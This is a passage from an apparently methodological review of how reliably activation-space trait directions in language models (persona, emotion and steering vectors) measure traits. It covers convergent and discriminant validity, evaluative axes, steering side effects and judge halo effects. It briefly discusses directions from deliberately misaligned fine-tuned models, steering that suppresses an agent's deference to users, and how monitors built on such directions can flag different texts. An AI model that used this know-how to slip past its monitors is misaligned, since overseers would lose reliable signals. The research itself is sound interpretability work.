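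The regression result is weaker than it looks because the directions at all three positions were extracted from the same characters and prompts. If the most extraverted characters come from comedies, the extraversion direction can include comic tone at every position. Agreement across positions would then reflect this shared error as well as the trait. Frising and Balcells could check this by extracting a direction at one position from half of the characters and comparing it with a direction extracted at another position from the other half.

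Overfitting adds to the uncertainty. The researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting the regression. Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, so there are at most 41 averages to fit, while the activations have 8,192 coordinates. Many directions therefore fit the scores perfectly, and the fitting method determines which one the researchers get. Low overlap between traits is also weak evidence, since unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

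Frising and Balcells tested the directions on new material, adjectives that describe the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated the two groups, most clearly in the middle and later layers. This is evidence that the directions respond to the right vocabulary. To complete the matrix, Frising and Balcells would need trait directions from a different kind of text, such as stories that never use words from the questionnaire.

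### Six emotions from text and images

Switching from words to pictures is a much larger change of method. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that accept both text and images. They used seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of photographs of real faces, computer-generated portraits, and computer-generated scenes meant to evoke an emotion. Six emotions and seven sources give 42 directions per model.

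For each source, the researchers averaged each emotion's activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then subtracted the average over all six emotions and removed the main directions along which neutral examples varied. Within a model, the text and image directions for the same emotion had cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 across 36 combinations of text source, image source and model. These are lower than the cosines of up to 0.5 that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found between directions for evil from different kinds of text.

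Subtracting the average over emotions limits what the rest of the matrix can show. It forces the different-trait within-method cosines to average -0.2, whatever the model represents, so even a same-trait cosine of 0.15 will exceed that average. It also fixes the different-trait cross-method average at minus one-fifth of the same-trait value, or about -0.03 to -0.06. A proper test of discriminant validity would need either the cosines for particular pairs, such as fear and surprise, or the uncentred directions.

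Random error may explain some of the low agreement. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compared directions extracted from text with those extracted from images in three other models. Split-half cosines were at least 0.91 for most directions but between 0.45 and 0.84 for emotion and spatial concepts extracted from images in two of the models.

Xing and colleagues ran a second test that does not require the text and image directions to match. They found the orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that best aligned the text directions for five emotions with the image directions for the same five, then applied it to the sixth. For one collection of faces and the two kinds of generated image, the cosine for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons were more than two standard deviations above the results with shuffled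 labels. For the other collection of faces, RAF-DB, the cosine was 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine comparisons exceeded that threshold.

An orthogonal transformation preserves the angles between directions, so it can predict the sixth emotion only if both sources arrange the emotions similarly. The test is therefore close to Campbell and Fiske's last criterion, that relations between traits should follow the same pattern for every method, but it cannot replace the requirement for same-trait agreement. Text and image directions within one model use the same coordinates, so a cosine of 0.2 means that they point in rather different directions.

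Different models have different coordinates, so comparing their directions requires a map between them. Without one, directions for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero. A map fitted to five emotions gave a mean cosine of 0.31 for the sixth. A map fitted to the two models' activations for ordinary photographs, without emotion labels, gave 0.47, and one fitted to neutral faces gave 0.70. The last two maps are stronger evidence because they were fitted without the emotion directions.

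The study also compared the effect of changing the source with that of changing the model. It applied RSA to the cosines between the six emotions, and it used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of inner products and equals 1 when they are proportional.

| Change | Median RSA | Median CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different model, same source | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Different source, same model | 0.66 | 0.90 |

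Changing the source altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. Many of the largest differences came from RAF-DB, whose directions put disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. The other sources more often put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Researchers who repeat an analysis on several models with one set of texts may therefore get consistent results that depend on those texts.

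The CKA of 0.90 sounds high, but six centred directions will have a high CKA even if their arrangements are unrelated. If $p_k$ is the share of variance along the $k$th principal component, and both sets have the same shares, the expected value for unrelated arrangements is

$$\frac{1/5}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The first component explained 30% to 46% of the variance, and the first two together explained 55% to 75%. Using the midpoint of each range and dividing the remaining variance equally among the other three components gives about 0.77. The RSA values are easier to interpret because unrelated patterns would average near 0, though each value depends on only 15 pairs of emotions.

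### Four cues and one trait

In their work on whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint, Nguyen and colleagues built directions in four ways for each of four cues: a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how to fool the grader, and an unethical insider tip. It is not obvious which of these two factors is the trait. The table shows the cosines between directions at a common layer.

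| Comparison | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in means from written reasoning and from templates, professor cue | 0.26 | -0.01 | 0.80 |
| Two optimised vectors, professor cue | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Difference in means and optimised vector, professor cue | -0.03 to 0.02 | -0.02 to 0.04 | -0.03 to 0.03 |
| Different cues, templates only (mean) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

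The researchers wanted a direction for acknowledging a hint of any kind, so the cues are better seen as different prompt sources for one trait than as distinct traits. On that reading, the mean cosine of 0.88 between different cues within one method in Gemma-3 12B is evidence for convergent validity. If the cues were treated as distinct traits, the directions would fail to show discriminant validity even in this model, because 0.88 is higher than the 0.80 between methods for the same cue.

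That evidence is limited because the templates for different cues may use similar wording. Directions from the models' own reasoning gave less consistent results, though they also came from different layers. Nguyen and colleagues report a cosine of -0.84 between the directions for the grader hint and the insider tip in Gemma-3 4B, but do not try to explain it.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the difference between models in the first row. The comparison used layer 15 in Gemma-3 12B, layer 9 in Qwen-3.5 9B and layer 3 in Gemma-3 4B. The researchers chose these layers using the overfitted probes described earlier. In a similar comparison across three sets of questions in Gemma-3 12B, the directions from layers 10 and 15 had a cosine of 0.78, but the direction from layer 3 had cosines of only 0.04 and 0.15 with those two.

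The matrix has two major gaps. It compares methods only on the professor cue, so it has no cosines between different cues across methods. More importantly, it includes no second trait. A direction for writing longer explanations or for mentioning any detail of the prompt might agree just as well with these directions, and either would be a plausible alternative interpretation.

### The results side by side

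The table lists the cosines that matter most for the central comparison, with the main missing evidence for each study.

| Study | Traits | Methods | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | 6 roles | 2 groups of questions | 0.79 and 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.79 for two similar pairs | Within-method values for 13 pairs |
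| Kuli | 4 emotions | 2 halves of the speakers | 0.65 for anger, 0.60 for happiness | 0.69 for anger and happiness | A less similar method |
| Opiełka and colleagues, function vectors | 7 relations | 3 formats | Near 0 | About 0.90 | Reliabilities |
| Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors | 7 relations | 3 formats | Clusters by relation | About 0.55 | Heads chosen on separate data |
| Frising and Balcells, regression | 5 personality traits | 3 token positions | Reasonable alignment | Low | Other texts and characters |
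| Frising and Balcells, singular value decomposition | 5 personality traits | 3 token positions | Near 0 | Tend to align | A calculation that uses the trait scores |
| Xing and colleagues | 6 emotions | 7 sources | 0.15 to 0.31 between text and images | About -0.2 on average, because of centring | Uncentred values |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1 trait with 4 cues | 4 ways of building directions | -0.03 to 0.80 | None | A second trait |

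Same-trait agreement is generally higher when the methods are more similar. It is close to 0.8 when only the questions change, about 0.6 when the speakers change, and at most 0.31 between text and images. This pattern is loose because the studies used different models, traits and calculations, but it suggests that the passes in the first and fifth rows would be harder to repeat with less similar methods. None of these studies varied the extraction method, the prompt source and the layer independently for several traits.

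## When different traits share a good-versus-bad axis

A shared evaluative axis is a component common to the directions for different traits that runs from good traits to bad ones. It could make the directions for sycophancy and malice similar, even though flattering people and harming them are different behaviours. For emotions, the equivalent axis would run from pleasant to unpleasant.

### The pattern in the matrix

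Suppose a researcher extracts directions for sycophancy, malice and curiosity from system-prompted answers and again from stories. The sycophancy and malice directions from the system prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Three explanations of that value make different predictions about the rest of the matrix:

| Explanation | Sycophancy and malice, both from system prompts | Sycophancy from system prompts, malice from stories | Sycophancy from system prompts, curiosity from stories |
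|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the system prompts | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| A shared evaluative axis | High | High | Negative |
| A component common to all traits | High | High | High |

A method effect disappears when the method changes, unless the new method has the same flaw. The other two components remain, and the sign of the cosine between a good trait and a bad one shows which is larger.

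A researcher who uses only system prompts can't tell an evaluative axis from a flaw in the prompts, even if the study includes both good and bad traits. If the prompts for bad traits produce theatrical villains and those for good traits produce a sober assistant, the difference in tone will make the directions for bad traits more similar to each other and less similar to those for good traits. Repeating the measurement with stories about understated villains would show whether tone is responsible.

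The published matrices described above show how closely directions for different traits agree across methods, but they don't give separate results for good and bad traits. The evidence about a good-versus-bad axis comes mainly from studies that used one method on many traits.

### Fine-tuned models whose directions all agree

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) obtained trait directions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on answers that showed one trait, such as caring about people, honesty-humility, self-preservation or acquiring resources.

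The researchers then gave 50 neutral prompts to every copy and the original model. They subtracted the original's average activation at layer 31 from each copy's average to get one direction per trait. The cosine was positive for all 276 pairs of the 24 directions, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Even traits that tend to oppose each other in behaviour had directions that pointed partly the same way.

Most of this agreement came from a component that Hunter and colleagues call a "fine-tuned" drift. It made up about 52% of each direction's length, or about 27% of its squared length, so it added roughly 0.27 to every cosine. The drift is a component common to all traits, because it raised the cosines between good and bad traits, which an evaluative axis would have lowered.

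This kind of drift is likely whenever researchers compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Each of the 24 copies had learned from a set of example answers, and the original had not. Anything the sets had in common, such as format or typical length, could therefore affect all the directions. Persona vectors avoid this problem because they compare two sets of answers from the same model. Subtracting the direction of a copy fine-tuned on neutral answers would probably remove much of the drift.

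Hunter and colleagues trained newer models on neutral examples, but measured the effect on behaviour, not on activations. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted trait scores about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did. On average, training on other traits also moved this model towards the behaviour of its base version, the model before it was trained as an assistant. A shift towards base behaviour cannot explain the drift in the 24 directions, because those copies started from a base model.

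After removing the drift, the researchers checked whether opposite traits had opposite directions. The directions of these traits were no more opposed than those of random pairs (p = 0.68). This is some evidence against a strong evaluative axis, but the test was not designed to find one. The researchers chose the opposite pairs from patterns in the models' behaviour, and some pairs, such as honesty-humility versus utilitarian ethics, had little to do with good and bad. A direct test would label each trait as good or bad in advance and compare pairs on the same side with pairs on opposite sides.

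The study also used only one method for these directions. If the training answers for several traits shared a style, the similarity left after the drift was removed could come from that style.

### Competence and warmth in 385 trait directions

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied 385 trait scales, each with two opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play fictional characters known for one end or the other, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, introduced in the prompt as "known for being cunning". Characters from both ends responded to the same ten scenarios, and a judge kept only the responses that clearly showed the intended end. Each scale's direction is the difference between the average activations for its two ends at layer 20.

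The first principal component of these directions explained 37% of their variance, and the second explained 22%. Competence scales, such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy, contributed most to the first, and warmth scales, such as kind–cruel and forgiving–vengeful, contributed most to the second. Geng and colleagues compare the two components to the intellectual and social good-versus-bad axes that psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgements of trait words.

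If there is a single evaluative axis, the directions for kind and diligent should have a clearly positive cosine, since both traits are good. If there are two unrelated axes, one for warmth and one for competence, kind should resemble forgiving and diligent should resemble knowledgeable, but the cosine between kind and diligent should be near zero. The first component would probably mix warm and competent traits if they overlapped strongly, but the scales listed for it nearly all concern ability, which favours two axes.

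However, a list of the most extreme scales can leave out a moderate overlap. The average cosine between warm and competent traits would be more informative, but only if all the scales ran from bad to good. In this study, the order of each scale's ends was arbitrary, and swapping kind–cruel to cruel–kind reverses the sign of all its cosines with other scales.

The arbitrary order also explains why the directions can look unrelated on average. The mean cosine between different scales was only 0.003, but positive and negative values cancel. The participation ratio $D$, described above, gives a better idea of the overlap. For $n$ directions of equal length with an average near zero,

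$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,u} \cos^2(v_t, v_u) \approx \frac{1}{D}$$

where the sum includes each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. The study reports $D = 5.16$ for the 385 directions. Leaving out the self-comparisons, the mean squared cosine is about 0.19, so a typical cosine between different scales is about 0.44 in absolute value.

This affects the study's comparison of same-trait and different-trait agreement. Geng and colleagues extracted separate directions from different pairs of characters. Directions for the same scale had a median similarity of 0.595, and directions for different scales had a median of 0.003. Positive and negative values cancel in the second figure too. Ignoring sign, a different-trait similarity is probably about 0.3 in typical size, after allowing for the extra noise in directions from a single pair of characters. Same-trait agreement is still clearly higher, but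 about twice as high rather than two hundred times. All the directions for a scale also used the same scenarios and trait words, which may have raised the 0.595.

### Calm traits and the default assistant

The 240 trait directions in Lu and colleagues' study of the default assistant also vary mostly along a few dimensions. Four principal components explain 70% of their variance in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven do in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component runs from what the researchers call regulated traits, such as calm, to reactive ones, such as edgy. In Llama, it runs from agreeable traits, such as diplomatic and supportive, to antagonistic ones, such as petty and bitter.

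Llama's component looks more like an evaluative axis than Gemma's or Qwen's. In Gemma, whimsical and goofy are near the reactive end, though neither is much of a fault. In Qwen, solemn is near the regulated end, though it isn't much of a virtue. Lu and colleagues interpret the component as resemblance to the default assistant, which is hard to separate from goodness because developers train assistants to behave well. Traits that are good but unlike an assistant can help distinguish the two. In Gemma, poetic and romantic were among the traits least similar to the default assistant, alongside petty, so resemblance to the assistant is the better explanation for that model.

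The ten personality directions in *PERSONA* show a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes directions from different personality dimensions as having little in common, but the original paper reports several large exceptions:

| Pair | Cosine | Fits a good-versus-bad axis | Fits a regulated-versus-reactive axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
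| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Calm and careless | -0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | No | Yes |

Being outgoing is usually good or neutral, so a good-versus-bad axis doesn't explain its similarity to carelessness. If outgoing, nervous and careless behaviour are all reactive, a single reactivity axis can explain all four values.

Feng and colleagues, who made these directions, attribute the values to cultural stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that outgoing people are impulsive. This account is compatible with a shared good-versus-bad axis, since stereotypes could be the reason the directions overlap along that axis. But they proposed the stereotypes after seeing the cosines, and could easily have found one for almost any pair of traits.

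The trait definitions offer a simpler explanation for the odd pair. *PERSONA* defines careless people as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, much as many people would describe someone outgoing. The model's usual behaviour may also contribute, as with the clinician traits described earlier. Without steering, it scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. All ten directions came from one method, so the published cosines can't distinguish between these explanations.

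The evidence from these studies does not favour a single axis from good to bad. Warmth and competence form separate components in the largest set of traits, and the most consistent component in the other sets has more to do with composure or resemblance to an assistant. The choice of traits may partly explain these results, because a list with many intellectual traits tends to have a large component for intellect, and a list of conversational styles one for style.

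### Directions from misaligned models

If badness were one direction, models that had learned different kinds of bad behaviour should have similar directions. An informal analysis on a web forum compared six directions from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models had learned to give bad medical advice (two models from different groups), give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports, swear, or behave maliciously.

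According to the analysis, a shared component explains 60% to 80% of the similarity between the directions, but its detailed results contradict this. The cosine was 0.85 between the two medical directions and 0.75 between finance and sports. But the cosines between the medical directions and the swearing or malice directions ranged from -0.24 to -0.08. A single badness component large enough to dominate all six directions would have made these values positive.

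The first principal component explained 48.5% of the variance, but it separated the medical directions from those for swearing and malice. Its size is not evidence that the six directions share anything, because two groups of directions that point different ways can also produce a large first component.

This is weaker evidence than the studies of hundreds of traits. It covers only six models, the author describes it as a late draft, and the directions came from slightly different layers. The models also came from different research groups, so differences in training may have separated the directions as much as differences in behaviour did. The high cosine similarity between the two medical models' directions makes this less likely, at least for that pair.

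### Traits that really are related

Kind people are often forgiving, and a model that represents these traits accurately may use similar directions for them. Requiring different traits to have a cosine of zero would then penalise an accurate representation.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, give the best evidence that some overlap comes from the meanings of words. They studied the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they computed a direction by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words. They used no system prompts, characters or generated answers, so these could not have produced the similarities between directions.

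Many pairs of the 28 directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In Gemma-3-12B, these cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between human ratings of 301 words on the same scales. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to the words' projections onto the directions, the first component ran from bad to good in all three sizes of Gemma 3 they tested. The third component ran roughly from excited to calm, which resembles the regulated-versus-reactive component in the trait directions.

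Removing such overlaps can also remove meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening the embeddings lowered the correlation between words' projections and human ratings by about 20% on average.

The cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 are smaller than the typical value of 0.44 in the study of 385 trait scales. The prompts and characters in that study may have added overlap beyond what word meanings produce. Later layers may also bring related traits closer. The two studies also used different models and scales.

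Campbell and Fiske's comparisons still apply to related traits, but researchers should compare the agreement between different traits measured by different methods with an expected value rather than with zero. A real relation between two traits doesn't make a direction more specific to one of them. If a sycophancy direction mostly represents badness, a monitor that uses it will also respond to cold insults.

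### Expected values from people

Correlations between people's ratings are one source of expected values. Geng and colleagues used more than 77 million ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters to correlate every pair of their 385 scales. These correlations closely matched the similarities between the model's directions (r = 0.77), and still did after the researchers excluded pairs of near-synonyms (r = 0.71).

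Part of the match may be circular, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the characters for the prompts. If people rate the same characters as kind and warm, those characters can appear in the prompts for both scales and would make the two directions alike. On 220 scales where prompts worked both with and without character names, the match was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without them, so names cannot explain most of it.

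That comparison probably leaves out some of the worst traits, though. Without character names, the model gave too few usable answers for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales. A study that used only prompts without names would be less likely to detect an evaluative axis.

Ratings of characters can also contain a halo effect. Each volunteer rated only about 20 random character-trait pairs, so a character's kindness and intelligence ratings came mostly from different people. This limits the effect of any one person's favourites. But if nearly everyone admires the hero, the hero will get high ratings for both traits. An expected value based on these ratings would then include some of the good-versus-bad bias that the researcher wants to measure.

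Hunter and colleagues took expected values from published research on personality. In people, for example, honesty-humility and narcissism correlate at about -0.40. Before they removed the drift, none of the 276 cosines between fine-tuning directions was negative, so no pair could match a negative expected value.

The researchers used the human correlations to predict how training a model on one trait would change another. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a list of the relevant findings and had it score each trait on six personality factors. Each predicted change was 0.8 times the cosine between the two traits' factor scores, reduced further for traits without a close human equivalent. The predictions correlated at 0.32 with the observed changes in three newer models. The changes in one model correlated at about 0.69 with those in another.

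Human correlations therefore predicted behaviour only weakly, and they failed for some traits. For self-preservation, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was -0.14. Training on cooperation lowered agreeableness and raised punitiveness, the opposite of the prediction. Traits such as hallucination have no close human equivalent, so researchers will need another source of expected values for them.

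Judgements about content can fill this gap. People could read descriptions of two kinds of behaviour, with words like "harmful" and "admirable" removed, and rate how often a single action would count as both. Other people could rate how good or bad each trait is. If researchers collected both sets of ratings before extracting the directions, they couldn't adjust their expectations to fit the cosines.

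A regression can then separate expected similarity from an additional evaluative component. For directions of traits $t$ and $u$ found by different methods,

$$\cos(v_t, v_u) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, c_{tu} + \beta_2\, g_t\, g_u + \text{error}$$

where $c_{tu}$ is the rated similarity in content, and $g$ is 1 for a good trait and -1 for a bad one. The constant $\beta_0$ captures similarity common to all traits, and $\beta_2$ estimates how much traits agree because they are on the same side of the good-versus-bad axis.

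Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0.05, $\beta_1$ is 0.5 and $\beta_2$ is 0.3. If sycophancy and malice have a rated similarity of 0.2, the common component and their content predict a cosine of 0.15. The evaluative axis raises the prediction to 0.45. For sycophancy and a good trait with the same rated similarity, it lowers the prediction to -0.15. If $c_{tu}$ came from ratings with a halo effect, the content term would absorb some of the evaluative similarity and $\beta_2$ would be too low.

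If $\beta_2$ is large, researchers could remove the evaluative axis and repeat the analysis, but this may not make the traits independent in behaviour. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with directions for five personality traits. Compared with steering away from openness, steering towards it raised judged openness by 3.1 points and lowered judged neuroticism by 3.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. After they made all five directions exactly perpendicular, it still raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, and the model's answers had become less fluent.

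## Using steering effects as a further method

Two directions can point different ways and still have the same effect on a model's output. This is the main objection to judging convergence by angle, because a low cosine similarity between two sycophancy directions might not be a reason to doubt either label. Researchers can check by steering with each direction and comparing the effects, which gives a third measure of agreement alongside cosine similarity and score correlation.

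### Components that do not affect the output

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* puts the objection in mathematical form. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If steering is weak, the logits $o$ change roughly in proportion to the added vector:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

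The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose a vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then $J(v + v_0) = J v$, and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same output as steering with $v$. The same is true for any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and behaviour alone can't identify which of them represents the trait.

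The angle between two steering vectors with the same effect on the output can be large. Let $q$ be the share of a vector $v$'s squared length that comes from the component with no effect on the output. Reversing that component leaves the output unchanged and gives a vector whose cosine with $v$ is $1 - 2q$. If $q$ is 0.77, the cosine is -0.54.

The proof does not show how large $q$ is in real models. The paper estimates that 86% to 94% of activation space has no effect, but this estimate comes from how activations varied over 200 prompts. A direction along which activations rarely vary may still change the output when a researcher pushes them along it, and the authors say they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would have to be ineffective for every prompt.

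The argument applies only to steering. A monitor that uses $v + v_0$ gives a text the score $v \cdot h + v_0 \cdot h$, which generally differs from $v \cdot h$. Monitors that use two directions with identical steering effects can therefore flag different texts as showing the trait.

### Similar effects or no effects

The researchers tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference in means and a first principal component from the same 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the middle layer with each vector and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. The table gives the cosine between the two vectors and Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two vectors' average scores divided by the standard deviation.

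| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: $d$ | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | -0.33 | -0.07 | 0.24 | -0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | -0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | -0.11 | -0.32 | -0.10 |

The cosines range from -0.54 to 0.32, but the effects of any two vectors differ by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The paper concludes that the vectors are equivalent in behaviour.

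But two vectors will also have similar effects if neither does much. These ten values of $d$ compare the vectors with each other, not with the unsteered model, so they cannot rule this out. Sentiment in Llama is the most doubtful case because its two vectors point in largely opposite directions. The simplest explanation for their similar scores is that neither changed sentiment much.

The comparison is also imprecise. With 100 test prompts per vector, the number used in another of the paper's experiments, the 95% interval for $d$ extends roughly 0.28 on either side of the estimate, so an observed value of 0.19 would be compatible with a true difference of 0.47.

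In that other experiment, the researchers added random perpendicular vectors to the difference in means, and the trait scores again changed little. The logits did change, however, so these directions had an effect. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as the original steering had. The paper points out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the steered outputs less than replacing the original vector with a random one did. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. But if every vector moves the logits equally far in unrelated directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, even though every vector has an effect.

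A direction can measure a trait well and still have no measurable effect on behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for directions that represent abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations lowered the rate of such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction only just passed their validation test, removing it raised the rate by 1.4 points, and the interval included zero.

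To show that two directions have the same effect, a study should find that each clearly changes the trait score relative to the unsteered model, and that the difference between the two is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Nguyen and colleagues built nearly perpendicular hint vectors for Gemma-3 12B. These are a better example of equivalence than the sentiment vectors, because both types of hint vector raised acknowledgement by at least 24 points.

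### On-target and off-target effects

To build a behavioural version of the matrix, researchers steer the model with each trait's direction from each method and score every output for every trait. Let $E_{tm,u}$ be the change in the score for trait $u$ when they steer with the direction for trait $t$ from method $m$. The change is on-target if $u = t$ and off-target otherwise. The following values, on a scale of 100 points, are invented:

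| Steering direction | Sycophancy score | Malice score | Curiosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, from system prompts | +30 | +12 | -10 |
| Sycophancy, from stories | +26 | +10 | -8 |
| Malice, from system prompts | +24 | +28 | -12 |

The first two rows are similar, which is evidence of convergence. Some scores change more easily than others, so comparing values within a row can mislead. Comparing them within a column avoids this problem. In the first row, the on-target change of 30 is well above the off-target change of 12, but the malice direction also raises the sycophancy score by 24 points, only 6 fewer than the sycophancy direction does.

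If researchers adjust the steering strength until every direction produces the same on-target change, on-target agreement is guaranteed and only the off-target changes are informative. Strong steering can also damage the generated text, which may change many scores at once. Testing all the directions at the same several strengths makes both problems easier to see.

*PERSONA* reports good specificity for one pair of traits. Steering towards "nervous" raised the nervous score by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18% as much, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.60.

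Results from an AI agent were much worse. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model with five trait directions on 50 tasks. The model could run code, search the web, edit files or ask the user for help. Yap scored the traits from the model's actions and reported each change from the unsteered model as Cohen's $d$. The table compares each direction's effect on its own trait with its largest effect on any other trait.

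| Steering direction | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy) and -0.68 (deference) |
| Persistence | -0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) and -1.29 (deference) |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) and -1.29 (deference) |
| Deference | -0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) |

No direction affected its own trait more than every other trait, and the persistence and deference directions lowered the traits they were meant to raise. All five directions raised autonomy by 0.52 to 1.29 and lowered deference by as much. Yap concludes that they mainly change a single disposition to act independently instead of asking the user.

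The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did, so the two scores are exact opposites. A model that stopped using tools altogether also counted as autonomous. Yap found that the persistence and risk-taking directions mostly suppressed requests to the user without adding other actions, so their value of 1.29 may reflect a breakdown rather than independence.

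The cosines between the directions did not reveal the overlap, since none exceeded 0.086. Most of these directions came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk-taking directions came from the same layer and had a cosine of -0.065.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the largest behavioural matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models with 47 to 52 difference-in-means directions each, on 96 prompts, and had a language model score the outputs for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the off-target effects were statistically significant. One pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix.

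Cosine similarity between the directions explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric and steering effects need not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

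Ong and colleagues used only one extraction method, so their matrix has no values comparing different methods on the same trait. It can show that a direction has side effects, but not whether another method's direction for the same behaviour would have them too.

### The judge's halo effect

When a language model judge scores the outputs, it becomes part of the method and can add its own halo effect. If steering makes an answer warmer and the judge tends to score warm answers higher, the scores for honesty and competence may rise even though neither has changed. Extracting the direction from another kind of text will not reveal this bias, because the same judge still scores every output.

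Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models as essay graders. Their scores for different aspects of an essay reflected a common overall impression, known as a halo effect, but there was no credible evidence that this effect was stronger than in trained human graders. Scoring each aspect in a separate request halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges one criterion at a time.

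Ong and colleagues also scored each behaviour separately and checked for halo by scoring unsteered answers. The largest component explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance in those scores, compared with 64% in the steering matrix. This is evidence against a strong halo, but the figures are not fully comparable. Each value in the steering matrix is an average over many answers, which removes noise, so any common pattern explains more of the variance. Steered answers also differ more in length and detail, which could strengthen any halo.

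A second language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the judge's, but this agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both models share. When one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the judge's scores, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours, and only four behaviours reached the team's pass mark of 0.70.

Researchers therefore need to vary the scoring procedure as well as the direction. Human ratings, counts of actions and the model's own questionnaire answers have different weaknesses from those of a language-model judge. If a sycophancy direction raises sycophancy more than malice on two of these measures, a halo effect in the judge's scoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

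### Double-centring a matrix of 16 subscales

Hsu and colleagues measured steering effects without a judge. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct with a direction for each of their 16 psychological subscales and recorded its answers to questionnaire items from all 16. Instead of taking only the most likely answer, they calculated the expected one:

$$\mathrm{EV} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $k$ on a scale from 1 to $K$. Each entry $M_{st}$ in the steering-response matrix is the rate at which the expected answer on subscale $t$ rises with the strength of steering along direction $s$.

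Some directions may raise answers to every item, and some subscales may move easily whatever the direction. Double-centring removes both kinds of general shift:

$$\tilde M_{st} = M_{st} - \bar M_{s\cdot} - \bar M_{\cdot t} + \bar M$$

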